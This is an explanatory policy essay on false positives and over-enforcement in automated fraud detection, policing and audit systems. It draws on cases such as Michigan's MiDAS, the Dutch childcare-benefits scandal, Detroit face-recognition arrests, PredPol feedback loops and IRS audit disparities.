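The final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled after the computer raised them, or about 70% overall. The better-known figure of 93% comes from a partial review of some 22,000 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure at the time, and Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications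 draws concerns* (2026) still cites it.

A reversal does not always mean that the person owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent. But the agency had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way, and where it had averaged wages, it often lacked the weekly records to prove an overpayment.

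The state stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. It began refunding $20.8 million and, according to the broadcaster WKAR (2017), dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A court did not approve a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). By then, some of these people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

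### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. Officials investigated people with high scores and suspended their payments. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave non-citizens higher scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system, drawing on parliamentary papers and the data protection regulator's findings. The system was separate from SyRI.

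The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many after small mistakes such as a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare fees. They demanded that the parents repay large sums at once, and some parents lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model predicted which applications were inaccurate, but officials treated mistakes such as a missing signature as evidence of fraud. A correct prediction could therefore contribute to a false accusation, and a more accurate model would not have solved this problem. Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the scandal, alongside harsh laws, rigid officials and ignored warnings.

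Human review did little to help. An official had to examine each flagged application, but could not see why the model had given it a high score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before they began using the model.

The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million after finding that the authority's use of dual-nationality data was "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

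Compensation has been slow and has sometimes gone to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That comes to at least €600 million, and the ministry is not asking for it back. Senior officials had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The number of recognised victims is therefore a poor measure of how many people the authorities wronged.

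The government hopes to offer every eligible parent additional compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's cameras with his old driving-licence photograph. Detectives then put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case.

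Here, too, the second check repeated the mistake of the first, so the line-up wasn't separate evidence. Face-search software tends to find people who look like the suspect, so a witness who then picks one of them may only be confirming the resemblance.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose police search ten million photographs with software that wrongly matches one face in a million. They can expect about ten false matches, and if the offender's picture is not in the database, every match is false.

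Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000. The police also agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. In 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. They had again used a software match followed by a photo line-up, and prosecutors dropped the case about a month later. Lawsuits reveal such arrests one at a time, so they are little help in estimating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

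### Frozen bank accounts

Banks must monitor customers for money laundering and report anything suspicious. Suspicion requires much less evidence than proof. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) reports that banks have traditionally used fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits, but are moving to machine learning. If one customer in 1,000 launders money, a detector as accurate as the one in the first example would be wrong about 98 of every 100 people it flagged.

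A UK bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime will usually hold it and ask the authorities for permission to proceed. The authorities have seven working days to refuse. If they refuse, the payment can stay frozen for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by about six months. The bank may not be able to tell the customer why the payment is frozen, because "tipping off" a suspect is a crime.

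A customer who loses money as a result has little chance of compensation. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses after HSBC delayed his transfers while it reported its suspicions. An English court rejected the claim in 2012. The bank had to show that its staff really suspected wrongdoing, but not that they were right. This rule protects banks that make legally required reports in good faith, but innocent customers bear the loss.

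Pavlidis and colleagues argue that machine learning makes suspicion even harder to contest. When a rule flags a particular transaction, the customer can at least try to explain it. A model may flag a pattern across many payments and other people's accounts, and revise its score as new data arrive, so there may be no single act to explain. Secrecy also makes the scale of the problem hard to judge, since customers may never find out whether a money-laundering alert led their bank to freeze or close their accounts.

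### Whether exemptions were to blame

| Case | Method | Part played by a legal exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit, UK | Data matching | None |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | None |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Machine learning | None; the regulator found the use of nationality data unlawful |
| Arrests in Detroit | Machine learning | None; no federal law specifically regulated these searches |
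| Frozen bank accounts | Fixed rules and, increasingly, machine learning | A large part; banks do not have to give reasons where that would tip off a suspect |

Defenders of exemptions can fairly say that exemptions from AI law did not cause the best-known failures. Most of these cases began before such laws existed, and some operators broke the laws that did apply. Similar systems in the future may also fall outside the EU's AI Act without an exemption, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, a European version of MiDAS would probably not count as AI under the Act.

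The cases do show what can happen without the safeguards that exemptions remove. Accuracy tests would probably have exposed Michigan's wage averaging, and reviewers who could see the reasons for a score might have cleared many Dutch parents. HMRC's scheme went wrong even though a government board reviewed and approved the data sharing before the pilot and again before the expansion. The board's role did not cover how HMRC handled enquiries, so HMRC had no duty to tell it about moving the payroll check.

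### How an error becomes lasting harm

Whether a false positive does lasting damage depends mostly on what the operator does next. A claimant whom DWP flags and then approves typically waits only one extra day for an advance. HMRC stopped payments first and investigated afterwards. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting in January. At current rates, a family with two children goes without about £45 for each week of a suspension.

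HMRC and Michigan both made accused people prove their innocence, and both counted a failure to reply against them. But people fail to reply for many reasons, such as moving house or not recognising an official email. In the first example, if one in five of the 49,500 wrongly flagged people did not reply, a rule that treats silence as guilt would penalise 9,900 of them, more than the number of fraudsters the detector caught.

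One of the plaintiffs in the Michigan case had stopped reading the agency's messages after her claim ended. Because she had not answered a questionnaire, MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud and issued a demand for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. She learned the full amount from her credit report while considering bankruptcy. Another plaintiff had moved and said she never received the letters. The state took almost $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. She accepted that she had misreported her earnings but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay about $6,800.

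People also need to know what they are accused of. A claimant who knows that her return flight is missing from the records can send a ferry ticket to show that she came back. If she knows only that her residence is in doubt, she may have to send months of bank statements and medical records, as some Child Benefit claimants did. Dutch parents often could not find out which document was missing, so they could not correct even a trivial mistake.

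Debts and records can remain after a false accusation is corrected. Carr writes that people in Michigan were still failing credit checks in 2024, long after the state had withdrawn its accusations. A refund does not bring back a repossessed house or a job that someone lost along with their car. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch regulator found that the tax authorities still held nationality data on 1.4 million people four years after they should have deleted it.

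The harm can also reach people nobody accused. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the Dutch MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask their government about a court ruling, published on 25 November, that holds the state liable for harm to the children of a parent affected by the scandal.

### Comparing machines with human investigators

Human investigators make many mistakes too. HMRC told the National Audit Office that about 50% of its other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error, and that around 40% of its former tax-credit enquiries did, so at least half of the people it investigated had done nothing wrong. By this measure the travel-data pilot, at 61%, did better than HMRC's usual methods.

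In the Michigan review, the state reversed 85% of the computer's findings and 44% of those that involved an investigator. The 44% doesn't measure how often people err when they work independently, because the computer had chosen the cases in both groups and staff may have been applying the same logic trees. The investigators may also have had easier cases. In the year to September 2016, judges overturned or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong.

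A fair test would randomly assign similar cases to staff with the software and staff without it, then have independent reviewers check a sample from both groups, including people who were not flagged. None of these operators appears to have done this, so it is unclear whether software or staff wrongly flag people more often.

Missed fraud also does harm. HMRC loses an estimated £270 million a year to fraud and error in Child Benefit, about 2% of what it pays out. A family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the department until the child is 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years. The alternative to targeted checks may be to ask all 6.9 million families to regularly prove their eligibility, which would take much more of honest people's time.

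Low precision alone is therefore not a reason to reject a detector. In the cost table, the loose threshold does the least harm when a wrongful flag costs £20, even though about 85% of its flags are wrong. HMRC's current process is closer to this low-cost case, because people keep their payments while they answer the first letter. The same number of false positives would do much more harm if each one meant an arrest or a demand for four times the money.

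A bad rule in software, such as Michigan's wage averaging, affects everyone it covers, while a careless investigator harms only the people whose cases she handles. The software's mistake can also be quicker to correct, because the operator can recheck every case in the same way. HMRC did this within weeks, but Michigan didn't finish its review until August 2017, two years after it had switched off the automatic findings.

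## Why these systems drift toward too much enforcement

Over-enforcement means more flags, checks or penalties than the law's purpose justifies. Many wrongful flags come from a bad rule that the operator can find and remove, but over-enforcement can build up even when every rule works as intended. Counting checks is not enough to identify it. A tax office that audits half of all large evaders, finds evasion in nearly every audit and treats similar people alike is strict, but it is enforcing the law accurately.

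One way to measure over-enforcement is by what extra checks achieve. Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 checks and finds 600 frauds, then makes another 1,000 and finds only 20. If stopping a fraud saves £1,000 and a needless check does £200 of harm, the extra checks save £20,000 and do £196,000 of harm, even though a respectable-looking 31% of all the office's checks find fraud. The extra checks would be barely worthwhile if each needless one did only £20 of harm.

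Another way is to compare how heavily enforcement falls on people who have done the same thing. Officials at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) believe that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. If the IRS audited 3% of people who underpaid by $5,000 in one town and 1% in another, enforcement would be three times as heavy in the first town, but that ratio would not show whether the agency audited the first town too much or the second too little. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing how much unflagged people underpay, which usually means auditing some taxpayers at random.

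### Records that follow the patrols

Police record an offence only if somebody reports it or an officer finds it. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, where it finds one more. After ten days the records are 21 and 10, and after a year they are 376 and 10, although crime in the two districts is still equal. Every recorded offence is real, so a test that checked only for false accusations would not detect a problem.

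PredPol, a program that many US police forces have used to predict where crime will happen, works on a subtler version of this principle. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. Its predicted rate for an area at time *t* is

*μ* + Σ *θω* e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *tᵢ* is the time of each past incident, *θ* sets how much additional crime the model predicts after an incident, and *ω* sets how quickly that effect fades. The formula includes only incidents police know about, which may not match the crimes that took place.

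Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although the surveys found similar drug use among all races. When they also simulated patrols finding extra crime in the targeted areas, the predictions moved further from the survey-based estimate.

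This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it did not use predictions any police force had acted on. PredPol's makers reply that the algorithm uses no data on race, but records of where police made drug arrests can reflect past bias without mentioning race. A stronger reply is that drug crime is unusual because police mostly discover it themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries.

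*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a milder rule, under which police choose a district at random, with odds proportional to its recorded offences. The rule works like drawing from an urn that holds, say, 11 red balls and 10 black ones. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they find an offence, they add another ball of the same colour.

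If crime is equal in the two districts, each one's share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random value. Starting from 11 and 10, the first district's final share averages 52%, but in about one case in three it is below 42% or above 63%. More data does not correct the imbalance, because the earlier records determine where the police collect new data.

If crime differs even slightly between two districts, nearly all patrols eventually go to the one with more. When a patrol has an 11% chance of finding an offence in one district and a 10% chance in the other, this would typically take billions of recorded offences, so it matters little in practice. It happens much faster when the gap is larger and old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. In a 1,000-day simulation with the Oakland data, the model eventually sent 100% of patrols to the busier of two areas, although estimated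 drug use justified sending 57%. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

As a simple correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose a patrol spends 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and records one offence a day in each. If the police randomly discard 90% of the first district's 90 records and 10% of the second's 10, about nine remain for each, which correctly indicates equal crime. The same filter worked on PredPol without any change to the program. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

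The correction needs accurate logs of where patrols went, and it fails if police never visit a district, as in the first example, because there are then no records to adjust. It also assumes that patrols find crime and residents report it at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is often wrong. For example, a police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a mother who called the police whenever her child was out after 10pm, then called back about half an hour later to say everything was fine. The force's model came to predict that children went missing at 10pm, until the modeller removed her calls by hand.

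An exemption can make feedback loops worse. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave software that only maps places outside the high-risk category, so this duty would not apply to the type of system whose feedback loops researchers have studied most closely. Secrecy also makes these loops harder to study. The Markup attributes the shortage of independent studies of predictive policing to companies' refusal to release their raw data.

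### The Los Angeles trial

The most direct evidence against these fears comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

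Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on analyst days and algorithm days. Among the Black, Latino and white people arrested, 41% were Black on both kinds of day, and the Latino share was 45% on analyst days and 46% on algorithm days. Neither difference was statistically significant, and total arrests did not rise.

Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days. But the algorithm had selected areas with much more reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell.

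| Division | Arrests in target areas: analyst / algorithm | Arrests per 100 reported crimes | Black share of arrests in target areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 | 6% / 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 26% / 26% |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 | 70% / 76% |

The Black share of arrests in the target areas rose in two divisions. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. In Southwest, the figures are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 15 percentage points.

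The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who were also looking for crime hot spots. If both sent officers to the same neighbourhoods for the same bad reasons, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say that they did not test whether arrests were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest, but they think it unlikely that these rose while arrests did not.

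The study's design was poorly suited to finding feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, but not arrests. The police also alternated between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps on different days in the same divisions. If patrols on algorithm days changed the crime records, the next analyst map could reflect the change too, so comparing days would miss a bias that built up slowly in both.

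PredPol's founders carried out the research, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so they had an interest in the result. But they published the figures that show its limits, and they warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply such methods to arrests or to offences that officers have discretion to pursue. The trial is good evidence that a program based on victims' reports need not change who gets arrested in the short term, but it is not evidence about a program based on drug arrests, which Lum and Isaac simulated.

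Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, after years of local resistance. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year and that Oakland followed in 2021.

### What the system is told to find

A system can also over-enforce because its operator has set it to look for the wrong thing. US tax audits provide the clearest evidence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. They estimated race from people's names and neighbourhoods, because the IRS does not record it, and found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

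Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low to moderate incomes. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of others. Because the IRS also audits some people at random, the researchers could compare claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. At every level of underpayment, Black claimants were audited more often. By the standard IRS officials accept, this is over-enforcement against Black claimants relative to others.

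The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing the same number of claimants. Some of their models looked for wrongly claimed credits, which is the publicly stated aim of the main IRS program for auditing EITC claims. Others looked for total unpaid tax, whatever the reason. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical system with perfect information about each return would do.

| How the system selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
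|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Perfect knowledge of total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity and uncovered more unpaid tax. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, such as an unmarried partner's child who is not legally the claimant's. These errors are more common on Black claimants' returns, and Elzayn and colleagues suggest lower marriage rates are one reason. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide business income to appear poor enough for the credit, and this group is disproportionately not Black.

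The objective explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits, the gap would still be 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. Poor data may explain part of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A father who claims his own child may therefore appear unrelated to the child.

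The IRS has also blamed dishonest tax preparers who target Black and Latino communities. It estimated that Black people made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). That makes Black claimants about 1.4 times as likely as others to use such a preparer. Even if the IRS had audited only these preparers' clients, that difference would be far too small to explain a threefold gap.

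One practical argument for the old objective is that its audits take less staff time. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Targeting total unpaid tax would raise the average cost per audit from roughly $33 to $345. Each audit would find over $4,000 more in unpaid tax, although the IRS would not collect all of it. But with a fixed number of trained staff, the agency would have to do fewer audits at first.

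An exemption mostly hides a bad objective. A model that looks for wrongly claimed credits can do well on an accuracy test because it does find them, but someone still has to ask whether the agency should prioritise them. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document what the system is designed to optimise, so a supervisor can at least see that choice, but an exempt provider does not have to document it. No exemption from AI law caused the American audit disparity, but the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their risk of audit. The researchers could measure the disparity because the agency gave them access to its data.

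### What the IRS did next

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate in a letter that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits, and changes to how the agency chose cases (IRS, 2023). The agency had already adjusted how its scoring used information about where children live.

The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 financial year, 53% fewer than the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model, filled in many of the missing parental records and planned trials of two machine-learning models. One model looks for false business expenses, and its trial is meant to test whether focusing on larger sums would reduce the disparity.

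Fewer audits mean fewer people wrongly or needlessly audited, but the ratio between groups could stay the same. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet on racial disparity and had set no measurable goal for reducing it. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Job cuts have since reduced the number of audits. *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald) reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. Among individuals, audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell from about 58,000 to 43,000, and audits of everyone else fell from 329,000 to 264,000 (Taxgirl, 2026), so the percentage drop was somewhat larger for the rich. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that people on middle incomes were still the least likely to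 be audited.

Cuts can make enforcement too weak overall and too heavy on one group at the same time. A former IRS official said at a Brookings event (2026) that earlier cutbacks had shifted audits towards people on lower incomes, because staff can do those audits by post. Yet Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

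### Rewards for flagging people

Operators choose objectives partly in response to criticism, and most criticism concerns the offences they miss. Newspapers can easily report that an agency paid a fraudster, but they seldom cover a claimant whose money arrives six weeks late. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal did bring down a government, but only after officials had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents.

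The IRS's focus on credits seems to have developed this way. The government publishes an estimate of improper tax credit payments. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity, reports on these payments led Congress and two watchdogs to push for more EITC audits, and the pressure influenced how officials set the audit algorithms. One of those watchdogs, TIGTA, later criticised the IRS for having no goal on racial disparity.

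The pressure to enforce more strictly may return, since the estimated rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025, as Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. This is a serious loss of public money and a good reason to act. But when the IRS freezes an honest family's refund for months before paying it, the delay adds nothing to the improper payment figure, so an agency that tries only to reduce that figure has little reason to avoid such delays.

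Savings targets can directly reward wrongful flags. Suppose a benefits office stops the claims of people who do not reply to its letters, and records a saving of £2,000 for each claim it stops. If one in four eligible people does not reply, the office records a £2,000 saving for each of them, even though they were entitled to the money.

| | Accurate batch | Inaccurate batch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
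| Ineligible people, all stopped | 600 | 100 |
| Eligible people | 400 | 900 |
| Eligible people stopped because they did not reply | 100 | 225 |
| Recorded savings | £1.4m | £650,000 |
| Savings from ineligible people | £1.2m | £200,000 |

In the inaccurate batch, more than two-thirds of the recorded savings come from people who were entitled to the money, but a manager who is £500,000 short of a target still has a reason to run the batch. This example is invented, but the IRS also generally refuses a credit when a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter. Elzayn and colleagues note that audits by letter are among the cheapest to conduct, and that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply.

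Money can also influence where police go. The former head of one country's predictive-policing strategy told Veale and colleagues that software positioned police helicopters "to optimise revenue". A force with that aim could favour places where fines are easy to collect over places where crime does the most harm. Another national lead found it hard to discuss fairness with officers, who tended to focus on "where they think they can catch someone".

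Rewards can also delay enforcement and make it harsher. An analyst at a tax agency worried that auditors whose pay depends on what they recover might discover a fraud and wait for it to grow before acting. A shopkeeper whose mistake is worth €1,000 a year would owe €1,000 if the auditor stepped in after one year, but €3,000 and perhaps a larger penalty after three. The auditor's findings also train the agency's next model, so it would learn from cases he had allowed to grow. The analyst was describing a risk, and Veale and colleagues give no example of an auditor who did this.

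Some incentives discourage flagging. An understaffed agency may avoid difficult cases, and a business that could lose honest customers has a reason to flag less.

Exemptions make this problem worse because they can free an operator from having to measure its false positives, the only figure its managers and supervisors could weigh against savings. The operator can then report its savings without reporting the harm to people it wrongly flagged.

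### From serious crime to small offences

Tools that governments introduce for serious threats often remain available for minor ones. In 2008, council staff in Poole, England, secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular primary school. The council relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which ministers had defended largely as a response to serious crime and terrorism. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful.

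Councils could do this without any change in the law, because the Act let them carry out this kind of surveillance to prevent or detect any crime. The limit to serious offences existed only in the public argument for these powers. Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval and, with a few exceptions, can use such surveillance only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least six months.

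The Poole case involved people rather than AI, and one case cannot show how often tools spread in this way. But software makes this spread easier. The council had to pay staff to watch a house, whereas a police force that already has face-recognition cameras can add people wanted for minor offences to its watchlist at almost no extra cost.

A system can over-enforce when its purpose changes, even if it remains just as accurate. If the benefit of catching a violent offender is ten times the harm of stopping an innocent person, then under the standard formula for thresholds, police should act on any alert with more than a 9% chance of being right. If the benefit of catching a shoplifter is no greater than that harm, the chance should be above 50%. An alert with a 20% chance of being right therefore justifies a stop only in the first case. A police force that adds shoplifters to its watchlist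 without raising the threshold will stop too many people. The longer list will also produce more false alerts.

Using a program for a new purpose can also create a feedback loop that the original use didn't have. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol's method relied on victims' reports. If a police force used the same program to find drug offences, the program would be trained on records from patrols it had helped direct.

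Exemptions worsen this spread when they stay with a system whose use has changed. The EU's national-security exemption is fairly well designed on this point, because an intelligence service that starts investigating ordinary crimes can lose it. That limit is harder to enforce than to write, since someone outside the service has to discover the new use. The fraud exemption is weaker even as written, because a score that a bank justified as a defence against criminals can later affect ordinary lending decisions without the bank losing the exemption.

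## Testing whether such a system is aligned

A detector can do exactly what its operator asked and still enforce too much, so a test of alignment has to start with whom the system should serve. An adversarial-use system is meant to serve the public, but the operator chooses its objective, data and threshold. The system's behavior may differ from what the operator wants, which may in turn differ from what the public wants. A test that detects one of these gaps can miss the other.

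### A perfect detector and an honest mistake

A detector that perfectly maximises the money a benefits office recovers would always choose a cleaner who misread a form and owes €2,000 over a gang member who stole €20,000 and moved it abroad. The cleaner would repay everything because she is afraid of losing her home, while pursuing the gang member would bring in perhaps €500.

This detector works correctly and would pass any test of how well it predicts recoveries. The misalignment is between the office and the public, most of whom would rather the office pursued the gang. Improving the detector's predictions makes this misalignment more harmful, because a less accurate detector would sometimes pick the gang member by accident.

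Now suppose an office does want to catch fraud, and an honest claimant enters her rent in the wrong box. The office trained its detector on old files in which investigators had found anything wrong, whether fraud or a mistake, so the detector gives her a high score. The score correctly predicts that her form contains an error, but it is a false positive if the office treats it as a sign of fraud. If the office only wanted to phone people and help them fix their forms, the flag would help her. Someone therefore has to decide what the detector is for before anyone can count its errors.

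This happened in Rotterdam, which scored people on welfare from 2017 to 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the training data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under one label. The city maintained that the model did not detect fraud but estimated the chance that something was wrong with a benefit, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. By that description, the model works correctly when it gives a high score to someone who made an honest mistake. But investigators went into the homes of some people with high scores and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

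A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit studied the Rotterdam case. Its advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the purpose of a check should largely determine which profiling is acceptable. The committee recommends treating a claimant's mistake first as a failure of the system that the office and the claimant can correct together. It would allow more profiling for checks with this aim than for checks based on suspicion.

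Officials often decide by default which values matter most. According to a document from Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, the local audit office thought politicians should make this choice, because the city was leaving such decisions to its staff.

### Why complaints are a poor guide

Makers of ordinary products learn a lot from whether their users are satisfied. With a fraud detector, some complaints come from fraudsters, who have more reason to complain when the detector works.

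Suppose an office flags 600 fraudsters and 400 honest claimants, and 30% of the fraudsters and half of the honest claimants complain. It receives 380 complaints, 180 of them from fraudsters. The office then improves its detector, which now flags 1,400 fraudsters and 200 honest claimants. If the same proportions complain, complaints rise to 520, even though the office wrongly flags half as many people. An office that tried to minimise complaints from the people it scores would end up flagging nobody.

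Ignoring complaints is no better, because more than half of the original 380 were justified and the office cannot tell which ones without investigating. Complaints can also reveal a cause that error rates would not, such as the missing return journeys in HMRC's travel data. An office could investigate a random sample of complaints without presuming that complainants are honest or dishonest, and look for groups of complaints with the same cause.

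Surveys of trust also don't show how often a detector is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI and did not change people's basic rejection of it. Recipients may object to profiling however accurate it is, which is a legitimate view about what the benefits office should do.

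### What the error profile reveals

Cofone and Strandburg propose checking a system's error profile for signs that its operator is not serving the public. An operator tends to work hardest on fixing errors that outsiders notice or that cost it money, so the errors that remain are a clue to its priorities.

In a hypothetical example, two systems score the same 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. The table shows Cofone and Strandburg's reversed labels next to the usual ones.

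| Outcome | Usual label | Cofone and Strandburg's label | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim flagged | True positive | True negative | 480 | 120 |
| Honest claim flagged | False positive | False negative | 380 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claim paid | False negative | False positive | 20 | 380 |
| Honest claim paid | True negative | True positive | 9,120 | 9,480 |

Each system makes 400 mistakes and is 96% accurate. A system that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. An office that chooses A over B accepts 360 more wrongful flags to avoid 360 missed frauds, so it must consider a wrongful flag less harmful than a missed fraud. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a phone call, but hard to defend if it stops someone's rent money. Because both systems have the same accuracy, an outsider needs the error profile to see this choice and ask the office for its reasons.

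If both kinds of error are rare in every group, Cofone and Strandburg see little reason for suspicion. If both are common, they think the operator should have to justify using the system at all, although a crude first screening can make sense when a better one would be too expensive. In other cases, they check whether one kind of error is much more common than the other and whether the errors differ between groups.

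Some imbalance between the two kinds of error is justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let several guilty people go rather than convict one innocent person, and refusing food aid to a family that needs it probably does more harm than giving it to one that doesn't. A suspicious pattern of errors would therefore create only a presumption that the operator should disclose more, which the operator could rebut.

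An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. For example, a system with an overall error rate of 10% can be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the people scored. A system can also treat groups unequally even when its error rates for them are equal. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, was wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates, but it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as dangerous and white defendants as safe.

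The method needs more care with rare offences than Cofone and Strandburg give it, because they expect random errors to be symmetrical. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a detector is wrong about 5% of the honest claims and 5% of the fraudulent ones. It will miss five frauds and wrongly flag 495 honest claims, an imbalance due entirely to the rarity of fraud.

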